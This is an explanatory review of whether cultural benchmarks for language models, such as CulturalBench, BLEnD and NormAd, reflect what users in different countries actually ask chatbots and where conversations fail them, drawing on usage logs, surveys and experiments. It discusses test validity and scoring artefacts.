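# Do cultural benchmarks for language models measure what users face in conversation?

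## What cultural benchmarks are and what it means for one to be valid

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write replies to whatever people type by training on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A benchmark is a standard test for language models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and officials use the scores to compare models. A cultural benchmark tests whether a model knows or respects the facts, norms and values of different societies. These models have a large and mixed audience, with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT alone each week, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

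*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks and treats each one as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. In cultural benchmarks, the phenomenon has names such as cultural knowledge, alignment or adaptability. These benchmarks are usually static, meaning that a model answers each of a fixed set of questions once and is scored against stored answers. Three kinds of static benchmark are common.

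### Knowledge questions

*CulturalBench*, a test by Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), includes the question "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" The answer is a packet of tissues. The researchers objected to the sources of earlier tests because web pages such as Wikipedia's are often already in models' training data, opinion surveys cover few cultural concepts, and questions written by a language model may carry the biases the test should detect.

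The researchers asked annotators to describe something they had seen or done. An AI helper turned each description into a question with four options, and the annotators then tried the question on a model and reworded it to make it harder (one suggestion was to negate it). This produced more than 3,600 questions, and the researchers kept a little over 3,000 after removing those with no tie to a region. They then recruited five people for each region through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Recruits had to hold the relevant nationality and have lived mainly in the region before they turned 18. They could choose several options, say that no option was right, or say that they did not know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. That left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, including 142 with more than one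 correct answer.

The four-of-five rule gives a clean answer key, but it removed more than a third of the questions, some of them presumably about customs on which people from the same country disagree.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also covers everyday facts that are rarely written down online, but it uses the same 500 question templates for all 16 of its countries and regions. Chiu and colleagues let annotators choose what to ask about, so food dominates their Italian questions and religion is prominent in their Israeli ones. A typical BLEnD question is about common snacks for preschool children. Native speakers from every country proposed questions, and the team removed duplicates and any that could apply to only one place. Five locals then gave up to three short answers to each question, and a model scores a point if its answer matches any of theirs. A second, multiple-choice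 version takes its wrong options from other countries' answers. The whole set has about 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages.

On average, only 3.16 of the five BLEnD annotators gave the most popular answer to a question. The short-answer version keeps their differing answers in its answer key, whereas CulturalBench would have discarded many of these questions.

### Judgements about social norms

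A cultural norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour, which individuals may follow or reject. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests norms through very short stories. In one, Michael eagerly finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The stored answer is that this was not acceptable, because the story is assigned to Egypt, where, according to the benchmark's source, a guest should leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation.

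The story doesn't mention Egypt. The tester supplies the context separately, at one of three levels: the rule about leaving food, the country and a broad value (here, respect for the host's effort), or the country alone. The model then answers yes, no or neutral, where neutral means the behaviour neither follows nor breaks a norm.

The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities around the world. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the stories, and GPT-4 filtered them over three rounds, leaving 2,633 situations from 75 countries. People checked only samples of these. In a sample of 300, crowdworkers endorsed the links between source, rule, story and label 84.2% of the time on average. That rate is decent, but a fair number of items may still be doubtful.

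### Comparison with opinion surveys

The remaining kind of benchmark uses survey questions, which have no correct answers in the ordinary sense. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked national samples in more than 90 countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. One item asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers put such questions to a model, usually specifying a country, and measure how far its answers differ from those of people there. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, attribute the survey's popularity to its standardised multiple-choice format, which makes distributions of answers easy to compare.

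The usual measure for ordered answers is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. To calculate it for N ordered options, add up the gaps between the two cumulative shares at the N − 1 cut points between options. Dividing by N − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1. Suppose 40% of a country's respondents strongly agree with a statement, 40% agree, 15% disagree and 5% strongly disagree. For a model that always answers "agree", the gaps at the three cut points are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, so its distance is 0.65 / 3, or about 0.22. A model that always answers "strongly disagree" has a distance of about 0.72. No fixed answer has a smaller distance than "agree" here, and even "agree" can't reach zero because the respondents disagree with each other.

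Some scores are simpler. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for example, reduces each question to the weighted share of a population that answers on the affirmative side, and represents a culture as a list of these shares. Choosing the questions also takes judgement. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some survey items vary little between countries, while others capture people's lived experience more than their values.

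The value of a good score on this kind of test is less obvious. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with survey answers on 101 questions, and it declines to say that a closer match is always better. The survey records what people think, but not how they would like a chatbot to treat them. If users mention being from Jordan, some would want the model's own answer about religion to move towards the Jordanian average, while others would find that presumptuous.

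### The case for fixed questions

One good reason to use a static test is that it costs very little to run once the answer key exists. Chiu and colleagues tested 29 models on a version of CulturalBench with 6,784 true-or-false items, or almost 200,000 judgements. Human raters could not do that every time a company releases a model, and *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) notes that human evaluation in general is costly and hard to scale. Testing can quickly become expensive even without human raters. When Wang and colleagues typed benchmark questions into real chat products instead of sending them through the API (the channel by which other software reaches a model), they had to cut six standard tests from 28,659 items to 858.

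Fixed questions also make results comparable. Without a shared question set, it is hard to tell whether a model knows less about Ethiopia than about Spain or merely got harder questions. Myung and colleagues say they knew of no earlier work that put one question set to models across so many languages and cultures. Chiu and colleagues wrote CulturalBench only in English because a model with poor Bengali might otherwise look ignorant of Bangladesh.

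Another argument is that knowledge comes first. A model that has not learned the Egyptian custom about the plate cannot take it into account when someone asks for advice about a dinner. The NormAd results fit this. In 2024, when given the relevant rule, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of the situations correctly and Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small open model, 81.8%. Given only the country name, the best models managed 51–56%. Much of that drop plausibly came about because the models had to supply the norm themselves. But people given the rule scored 95.6% on a sample, so the models also made errors when they had all the knowledge they needed. These models are far behind those of late 2026 and the percentages will have dated, but the distinction Rao and colleagues built their benchmark around, between knowing a norm and applying it, still holds.

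### The charge of misalignment

Cultural adaptation means changing the content or manner of a reply to suit the user's cultural background. In *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (October 2025), Havaldar, Rai and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks of cultural adaptation are misaligned with "the actual challenges these models face" with users from diverse backgrounds. They consider factual tests important but argue that success on them does not carry over to communication style, and they set three requirements for any replacement.

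- It should be conversational, since users do not typically put multiple-choice trivia to a chatbot.
- It should be sensitive to style, because the right content can stay the same across cultures while the right degree of politeness, indirectness or humility changes.
- It should accept a range of answers, because norms vary within countries as well as between them.

Other critics make some of the same points. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, point out that people do not begin their questions to a chatbot with "in Spain" or "in the US", so a test that names the country gives the model help it would not get in real use. They also found that BLEnD's shared templates can produce questions that don't fit the culture, such as one about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, object that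 existing tests are dominated by encyclopedic trivia, when people want help with planning a trip or buying something online. Their own test places each question in a realistic scenario but still stores one brief answer per item, so it meets only part of what Havaldar and colleagues ask for.

Many useful tests look nothing like the activity they are for, so the fact that users do not ask multiple-choice questions is little reason on its own to consider a multiple-choice benchmark invalid.

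### Three kinds of validity

Many countries require learner drivers to pass a written test before they may drive alone. Calling it a good test could mean at least three things.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. A written driving test is supposed to measure knowledge of the rules of the road. If a candidate can pass by spotting that the longest option is usually right, or fail through poor reading, the score also reflects test-taking skill or reading ability. BLEnD has a similar problem. The 16 models it tested averaged 79.22% on American questions in English and 12.18% on Ethiopian questions in Amharic. Models did better when the questions about Ethiopia were in English, so the lower score reflects weak Amharic as well as limited knowledge of Ethiopia.

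Ecological validity is whether the test situation resembles the situation in which the quality matters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as whether a test "reflects the complexity of how systems are actually used". A written driving test, for example, has no traffic, rain or impatient driver behind, and the candidate knows from the question which sign to think about. Wang and colleagues split the idea into content (what goes into the model), task (what it has to do) and context (the setting of the exchange). Context alone can affect results. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the API and through the ordinary chat products, and accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. None of their nine benchmarks was cultural, so the gap may be a different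 size on cultural benchmarks.

Predictive validity is whether test scores forecast results outside the test. A written driving test has it if people who score well go on to have fewer accidents, and a cultural benchmark has it if models with higher scores serve real users better. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats this as central, because calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably in future. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) warns that better benchmark scores do not reliably mean greater usefulness, and proposes reweighting the questions until the ranking of models matches people's preferences.

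Writers on testing do not always separate construct, ecological and predictive validity, and Bean and colleagues place the last two under construct validity. The distinction is useful because a test can lack one kind of validity and still have another. A written driving test, for example, is a poor imitation of driving but might still predict accidents quite well. The complaint that cultural benchmarks do not look like conversation concerns their ecological validity. It gives reason to doubt their predictive validity but does not prove that they lack it. To prove that, someone would have to rank models by their benchmark scores, rank them again by how well they served people from the countries concerned, and compare the rankings. The papers on CulturalBench, BLEnD and NormAd report no such comparison. Myung and colleagues do report a correlation of 0.93 between their short-answer and multiple-choice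 results, but these are two versions of the same test. Cultural benchmarks are not unusual in this, since 31.2% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

A test item can depart from real use in several places, and Michael's clean plate is a convenient item to check them on.

- The request: NormAd wants a verdict on Michael, whereas a user might want help with a thank-you note to the host.
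- The clue to the user's background. The benchmark gives an explicit label, the name of a country. A user may offer only an implicit cue, such as a local shop or a form of greeting, or nothing at all.
- The linguistic style of the reply, meaning how polite, direct or modest it is as distinct from what it says. A one-word verdict has almost no style to score.
- The turns. In a multi-turn conversation each message depends on the earlier ones, including the model's own replies, so an early wrong guess about the user can affect everything after it.
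- The stand-ins for people. A test with turns needs someone to play the user and someone to mark the replies, and researchers can give both jobs to language models: a simulated user, which may work from a persona (a written profile of an invented person), and an AI judge.
- The answer key. Somebody decided that Michael was wrong, on behalf of everyone in Egypt. Nationality is serving there as a proxy for culture, a recorded trait in place of a person's actual background, and an Egyptian host might be delighted by the empty plate.

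## What users around the world ask for and where conversations fail them

The best evidence of how far Michael's plate is from real use comes from logs, the stored records of actual conversations. AI companies hold the largest logs, but they publish only summary figures, in categories they picked in advance, and they infer users' backgrounds from names or internet addresses.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected conversations directly from users. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants gave their age and gender, exported their entire ChatGPT history and uploaded it through a tool that first removed names and email addresses. The resulting 202,590 conversations go back to December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch,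 so the replies come from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

### What people ask for

The researchers sorted the conversations in two ways. First, GPT-4o assigned each one to one of 24 topics that OpenAI uses in its reports. Then software grouped conversations with similar meanings, without a preset list of topics, producing 36 to 53 groups per country. Language models proposed names for the groups, and the researchers checked them. The second method can find subjects missing from OpenAI's list, such as religion. The percentages below are shares of each country's conversations, and the four themes in the middle rows combine related groups.

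| | India | Nigeria | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 557 | 243 | 246 | 206 |
| Two largest groups | Health and wellness (8.0%), programming (7.7%) | Creative writing (10.4%), current affairs (7.0%) | Health and wellness (9.2%), social media and marketing (8.3%) | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), mathematics (6.6%) |
| Health | 10.1% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| Finance and earning money | 17.7% | 3.3% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
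| Translation and language | 5.4% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Religion | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Personal use | 61.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 55.4% |
| Mean turns per conversation | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 14.6 |

The zeros for religion mean only that no Indian or Brazilian group was given a religious name, and Nigeria's religious group also includes literature and philosophy. Percentages can vary a lot with the choice of categories, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. For example, programming makes up 7.6% of Indian conversations under OpenAI's scheme, but the theme that combines programming with other technical matters makes up 21%.

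Personal conversations make up 55 to 64% of the total in each of the four countries, more than work and coursework combined. Among work conversations, the most common topic is CVs and job applications in India (16.6%) and ways to earn money online in Pakistan (13.8%). Among personal conversations, health is the most common topic in India and Brazil. Brazilians also use ChatGPT to reflect on themselves and their emotions (7.6% of personal conversations), and Pakistanis use it to write greeting cards and messages for special occasions (3.8%), where the wrong degree of formality would be easy to notice.

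People increasingly ask ChatGPT to do tasks for them. These conversations grew from less than 20% of the total in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025, though requests for information or advice remained more common.

The conversations are also fairly long. The median is about six turns, and a few very long exchanges raise the means, which range from 11.6 to 14.6. A test with one question and one answer therefore leaves out most of a typical conversation.

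### Whose conversations the logs contain

Many researchers who want real conversations use WildChat, a public collection. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT through a research website if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same 24-topic classifier to WildChat and their own data, and found that programming made up a larger share of WildChat. It accounted for 34.4% of WildChat's Indian conversations, compared with 7.6% in their sample, and 17.3% of its Brazilian ones, compared with 2.4%.

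Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the gap to the kind of person who finds and uses a research website. That probably explains most of the gap, but timing may contribute too. WildChat's first million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's own logs show requests for technical help declining after 2023.

Fiction writing makes up 40.2% of WildChat's sampled British conversations, and about half of the Japanese ones are mainly requests for images. The British sample has 43,936 conversations from 445 people, or almost 100 each on average, so a few people who write a lot of fiction could have a large effect on the national figure. WildChat conversations are also short, averaging about 2.5 turns, although the two datasets may not count turns in the same way.

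In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) add that 53.7% of WildChat's queries are in English and 21.6% of its IP addresses are in the United States. They argue that researchers who choose test tasks from such data build the priorities of American and other Western users into their tests. They think evaluators overlook, for example, non-native speakers' need for help improving their English. The four-country logs are consistent with this need. Help with English is a separate group in Pakistan (4.7%), and questions about the meanings of words are the third-largest group in India (5.7%). In each country, users ask ChatGPT to edit or critique a text in between 4.9% and 8.2% of conversations.

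The Clickworker sample is also skewed. People who take small paid jobs online are more likely than most to ask about earning money online. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reply that the subject hardly appears in Nigeria, where they recruited the same way. That shows recruitment can't explain the differences between countries, but recruitment could still inflate the overall share of such questions. Two-thirds of the participants are men, and the average age is just under 30. The method also works mainly on English text, so it probably describes conversations in Hindi, Urdu or Hausa less accurately.

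Some users of language models would not appear in any collection of ChatGPT conversations. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight non-profit projects that together cover seven countries and 18 languages. PROMPTS, a health service, reaches about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria and handles around 1.1 million text messages a month. FarmerChat serves about 15,000 farmers in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and ASHABot about 5,000 Indian health workers. Several of the projects use speech recognition, and some run on WhatsApp or text messages. The researchers interviewed 17 developers and subject experts rather than users, so the study is better evidence of who these users are than of how well the systems serve them.

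### How users supply their own context

A much smaller collection shows how people word their requests. For *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) recruited 40 English-speaking professionals from more than 15 Indian cities through LinkedIn and WhatsApp. In August 2025 they submitted their most recent ChatGPT prompts, 238 in all, exactly as typed, including typos such as "pizzaa".

All 238 prompts were in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Some contained explicit labels, such as "in Mumbai" or "for Indian men". Others contained implicit cues, including sums in lakhs and crores (hundreds of thousands and tens of millions), lengths in gaj (roughly a yard), and a mention of karva chauth, a fast that many married Hindu women keep for their husbands. These users sometimes told ChatGPT where they were when they expected it to matter, though Branco and colleagues were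 right that people do not normally start a question with the name of their country.

Khona does not report how many prompts contained such details, and one person did all the coding. The prompts also look unusually long, averaging about 1,080 characters, compared with 197 for the Indian prompts in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data. Either these professionals give far more background than most people or a few long pasted documents raised the average. In both cases, the typical Indian user may not supply this much context.

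### What users say goes wrong

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could see from the logs what people typed, but not whether the replies helped them. Surveys come closer to measuring that. In June 2026 Cohere, a company that sells language models, published survey results in *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI*. It recruited 81 respondents from over 22 countries through social media and research communities. About half worked in technology or engineering, and 85.2% used AI at least daily. Cohere did not require them to say which models they had in mind.

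Of these respondents, 63% said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated AI's understanding of their culture below five on a ten-point scale. Among the 83% whose primary language was not English, 89.5% (about 60 of 67 people) said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers.

These percentages can't be read as rates for AI users in general, because people who have never noticed a cultural problem have little reason to fill in a survey about cultural awareness. Someone who uses AI every day can also easily meet the "at least once" threshold, which counts a person with one bad experience in two years the same as a person who has one every morning.

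The language result is easier to believe because Khona's participants wrote in English or Hinglish too. It also makes CulturalBench's English questions about life in Bangladesh seem slightly more realistic, since a Bangladeshi engineer may well use English with a chatbot. However, both samples consist largely of people who can switch to English, and neither survey would have reached a farmer who speaks only Amharic.

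The survey is most useful for its examples, whose value doesn't depend on the sampling.

- A speaker of Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, asked whether the number eleven tram was running, using its local nickname, and could not get an answer. The same person had no trouble asking in English about a Toronto subway line by its nicknames.
- Someone in Egypt asked, in English, "what is the average cost of a wedding" and got figures that had little to do with Egyptian weddings.
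- A German respondent complained that AI "messes up formality".
- People who write in Hindi or Punjabi said that replies lost the thread when they mixed languages, and that Western habits of communication made some replies sound unnatural or even impolite.
- Users of several languages, among them Korean, Italian and Egyptian Arabic, said that AI often gave them a Western account of historical events.

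A questionnaire in *Re³Culture*, a dataset project covering China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, asked more directly about demand. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of respondents considered cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary". Their reasons for avoiding AI on personal or ethical matters included its ignorance of their circumstances, its unreliability or bias, and a mismatch with their culture or values. Most thought better cultural alignment would make them more willing to use it.

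This is weak evidence of demand. Few people will say no when asked whether software should fit their culture, and the questions appear to have been part of the form that screened applicants for paid work on the same project. Yao and colleagues also looked at a less leading source, PRISM, an earlier project in which people from many countries chatted with language models and explained in their own words why they preferred one reply to another. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. A language model classified the explanations, and the chats involved older models, but it still seems likely that users mostly want a good answer and notice values when a reply conflicts with their own.

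Small details of a reply can bother users. Oh and colleagues reproduce a post from a Korean web forum whose writer had been typing to ChatGPT in informal Korean when it began to answer informally too. The writer had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a bit offended. Korean verb endings and vocabulary mark the relationship between speakers, and a person who speaks casually to an assistant may still expect polite speech in return. In English, matching the user's tone is usually harmless. The post is a single, lighthearted anecdote, and the writer concluded that it might be better to treat ChatGPT as a friend. Still, the information in the reply was fine, so a test that scores only the information would have passed it.

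### Experiments with real people

Surveys depend on people's memories and their own theories of what went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can assign people to different versions of a model and see what changes.

Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*, recruited 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. Participants answered questions about intercultural empathy (roughly, the ability to understand and feel with people from other cultures) before and after chatting with a bot for 10 to 15 rounds. The bot ran on Llama, a freely available model from Meta. They chatted in English, Spanish or Portuguese, depending on their country, about topics including abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified crops. They rated each of the bot's replies with an emoji,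 and at the end they tagged some replies with labels such as "culturally knowledgeable" or "disrespectful".

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three bots. The first presented the arguments that different groups in the participant's own country make. The second was also balanced but did not match the participant's culture. The third, the control, kept defending one side and gave no cultural background.

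The main findings are indirect effects of the bot on empathy, through users' reactions during the chat and their satisfaction with the bot. Americans with the second bot reacted more positively, and a more positive reaction was associated with higher empathy afterwards (indirect effect 0.038, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073). The indirect effect through satisfaction was 0.053. For Latin Americans the corresponding estimates were 0.013 and −0.001, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Latin Americans also used the "disrespectful" tag more often than Americans, whichever bot they had (b = 0.95, p = 0.043).

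Villanueva and colleagues attribute the differences to gaps in the model's knowledge of Latin America, which they trace to training data that was only about 5% non-English. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this because it randomised the bots' instructions and never varied their knowledge. Nationality was not randomised either, and the two groups differed in language and may have differed in how readily they criticise a chatbot or give a high rating. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores. A similar difference in habits could explain some of the difference here.

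The tag result doesn't fit the explanation well, because "disrespectful" describes a bot's manner, and a well-informed bot can be rude. The result could also be due to chance. If the researchers tested each of the eight tags separately, the tests were independent and the groups did not really differ, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The paper does report that Latin Americans were more likely to find the replies culturally unknowledgeable. That is more relevant to the explanation, but it is still only an impression, since nobody checked the replies for errors.

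The comments the paper quotes are just as hard to interpret. A Brazilian criticized both content and style, writing that a reply showed a lack of knowledge and looked like an essay for the national school-leaving exam. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to international markets, but an American might have asked for the same thing.

Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other also does not show that the groups differ. For the path through emotion, the reported estimates differ by 0.025, only about 1.2 times the standard error of that difference. The gap on the satisfaction path is larger, but it is hard to interpret because the standard error and confidence interval printed for Latin Americans are inconsistent with each other.

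It may also matter that the Americans' gains came from the bot that did not match their culture. An American who knows little about Colombia can enjoy an inaccurate account of Colombian opinion. A cleaner test of the knowledge explanation would give half of the bots an accurate briefing on the participant's country and change nothing else. If Latin Americans with the briefed bot complained less, missing knowledge would be a good explanation. For now, the study is better read as evidence that one Llama model, in the versions available by early 2025, gave two groups of people different experiences for reasons that are still unknown.

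In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions from psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT, an American chatbot, and ErnieBot, a Chinese one. Each model's answers largely reflected the norms and values of the culture its training data came from. In a second study, people worked with a model on creative tasks. Solutions to local tasks, but not global ones, were more useful when the person and the model came from the same culture, though they were no more novel. The researchers attribute the gain to "flow", or being absorbed in what one is doing, and report the same results from a field study that used reports from supervisors and their subordinates.

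The contrast between local and global tasks helps rule out the explanation that one chatbot was simply better, because its users should then have done better on both. But two chatbots from different countries differ in much more than the values they express. ErnieBot probably knows more about everyday life in China, and better facts would make a local plan more useful without making it more original. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that knowledge tests measure something that benefits users. Versions 3.5 and 4 of both products are several generations old, so the gap in local knowledge may have narrowed.

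*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a kind of failure that surveys would probably miss. In its experiment, 118 Indian and American participants wrote short texts on subjects chosen to bring out cultural practices and values, with AI suggestions as they typed in one condition and no AI in the other. The suggestions made both groups more productive, but Americans gained more, and Indians had to put in more effort for similar benefits. The suggestions also moved Indian participants' writing towards Western patterns.

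The researchers call this "AI colonialism", which is a strong term for a shift in some short texts, but the effect on people's writing is real, and the random assignment makes the suggestions its likely cause. People who accept a convenient phrase may never notice that the text has become less like their own, so they would have nothing to report to Cohere. Scoring against an answer key would also miss the shift, because each suggestion may be perfectly good English. The models of 2026 write much better than those of 2024, but better prose could make people accept more suggestions, so it is not obvious whether the effect has grown or shrunk.

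### Which failures a static test can catch

The complaints and findings fall roughly into problems with local facts, language, style and values, though several cases belong in more than one group.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could a static test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No answer about the number eleven tram (Cohere) | Language, local facts | Partly. It could test the dialect and the nickname, but not whether the tram is running today |
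| Wrong wedding costs for Egypt (Cohere) | Local facts, or a wrong guess about the user's country | Only the missing fact, if the question names Egypt |
| Trouble with mixed Hindi or Punjabi and English (Cohere) | Language | Yes, if it includes mixed-language questions |
| Informal replies in Korean (Oh and colleagues) | Style | Not by checking the information alone |
| Replies tagged as disrespectful (Villanueva and colleagues) | Style, perhaps values | Unlikely, because the complaint concerns replies within a particular conversation |
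| Western accounts of history (Cohere) | Values, local facts | Partly. It can check for omitted facts, but emphasis is harder to score |
| Indian writing moving towards Western patterns (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*) | Style | No, because the change is in the user's text |

Some of these failures are gaps in knowledge, and critics of static tests should concede that such tests can detect them. A question with a short stored answer can easily show whether a model knows what an Egyptian wedding costs, provided someone keeps the answer up to date. Asking in both English and the local language, as BLEnD does, can also help separate missing knowledge from a weak command of the language, which users usually can't do themselves.

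The wedding question also shows the limits of this. The user wrote in English and, in the version Cohere published, did not mention Egypt. The model may have lacked the Egyptian figure, or it may have had that figure but given another country's because it lacked the user's location. Both failures look the same to the user, but a test with the question "What does a wedding cost in Egypt?" would detect only the first. A model could pass that test and still give this user the wrong answer.

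The frequency of each kind of failure is unknown. When Cohere asked its respondents which tasks they would use AI for more if it had better cultural awareness, they most often named creative writing, translation and writing messages. Fewer named looking up local information or asking legal and medical questions. This suggests that language and style matter at least as much as facts, but the sample was 81 people, half of them in technology.

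### Topics in real use and topics in benchmarks

Cultural benchmarks tend to cover subjects that people associate with culture, such as food, table manners and religion. In the logs, cooking and diet account for 4.1% of Brazilian conversations, and religious questions for 3.0% of Pakistani ones. Health, translation, study, job applications and money take up more of the logs, but most of these subjects rarely appear in the examples given in benchmark papers.

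People also seem to associate culture with more ordinary parts of life when researchers let them choose. Yao and colleagues asked participants in four countries to pick situations that were realistic, important in their culture and likely to distinguish it from other cultures. Across more than 6,000 choices, family, education, work and personal decisions were among the most common subjects, while arts and traditions, the environment and religion came up less often. The participants chose from a list that GPT-5.2 had helped to filter, which may have shaped the result. Religion and politics were more prominent in Singapore than in the other countries.

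A benchmark can still be useful when its topics differ from those users ask about. A model that knows what Nigerian children eat may also know more about Nigerian clinics. If so, BLEnD's question about preschool snacks would be a reasonable sample of what the model knows about the country. Researchers would need to test the same models on both subjects to check this, and the usage logs are a sensible place to find the first subjects to test.

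The mismatch in tasks is harder to overcome. Suppose a Pakistani student wants to ask a professor for more time on an assignment. The student may need a translation from Urdu, a suitable greeting, an apology of the right length and a way to ask that does not sound like a demand. The subject is education, and a benchmark could easily include a question about Pakistani universities, but the correct answer would be of little use in writing the email. Oh and colleagues give a similar example from Korea, where an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. Tests of email writing usually treat the task as culturally neutral and ignore such conventions.

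It would help to know how many real conversations depend on culture in this way. Culture matters little for most programming or arithmetic and a great deal for a wedding speech. Health is somewhere in between, because the biology of a sore throat is the same everywhere but the food at home and the price of seeing a doctor vary. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified their conversations by topic and purpose, but neither label shows how much a conversation depends on culture. A request to edit a complaint to a phone company gets the same label as a request to edit a condolence letter to an elderly uncle.

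## What multiple-choice and survey scores show

A developer who wants to know how a model would handle that condolence letter usually has only static scores. To produce a score, a tester sends the model each question with some instructions, extracts the answer from the reply, compares it with the stored answer and averages the results. Changing any of these steps can change the score even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

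In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo, whose language has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. One was GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers limited each multiple-choice reply to 300 tokens (words or parts of words), and the reasoning often used up the limit. The model returned nothing for 60.5% of the questions, and every blank counted as wrong. When it answered, it was right 97% of the time. The researchers explain this and draw no conclusion about the model's cultural knowledge, but anyone who saw only the score would think the model was weak.

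### The same questions in two formats

Chiu and colleagues turned CulturalBench's multiple-choice questions into a true/false version, in which the model judges each of the four options separately and gets credit for the question only if all four judgements are right. In the benchmark's first release, with 1,227 questions, GPT-4o scored 61.5% on the true/false version, 27.3 points below its multiple-choice score. Llama-3-8b, the weakest model, scored 21.4%, and people scored 92.6%.

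Guessing explains little of GPT-4o's drop from 88.8% on the multiple-choice questions to 61.5% on the true/false version. Blind guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and a sixteenth of the true/false ones. If GPT-4o knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score k + (1 − k)/4 on multiple choice and k + (1 − k)/16 on true/false. Its scores therefore imply that k is about 85% for multiple choice and about 59% for true/false.

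The all-four rule may explain much more of the 27-point drop. A model that judges each statement correctly 88.6% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's multiple-choice score, would get all four right about 62% of the time if its errors were independent. Real errors are probably not independent, so this is only a rough calculation, but the drop doesn't have to mean that a quarter of the model's apparent knowledge was fake.

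Still, the multiple-choice and true/false formats test somewhat different things. Given four options, a model can choose the least bad one without judging whether it is good enough. Users don't normally list alternative answers with their questions, so the true/false format is probably a little closer to what they need.

Nobody seems to have published CulturalBench scores for the leading models of 2026. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports scores on the true/false version of 48.25% for GPT-5 and 64.71% for Llama-3-8b, but these figures aren't a sensible comparison of what the two models know, whichever way they were scored. If they follow the all-four rule, the score for Llama-3-8b, a small, old model, is triple its earlier score and higher than GPT-4o's. If they count each statement separately, a program that always answered "false" would score roughly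 73%, higher than both models, because most of the options are wrong.

Tests can also leave out the answer options. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on an extended version of BLEnD with more than 30 language-culture pairs. On the new short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt averaged 59.5%, as did the top-ranked team. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 85.2% for Singapore in English to 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic.

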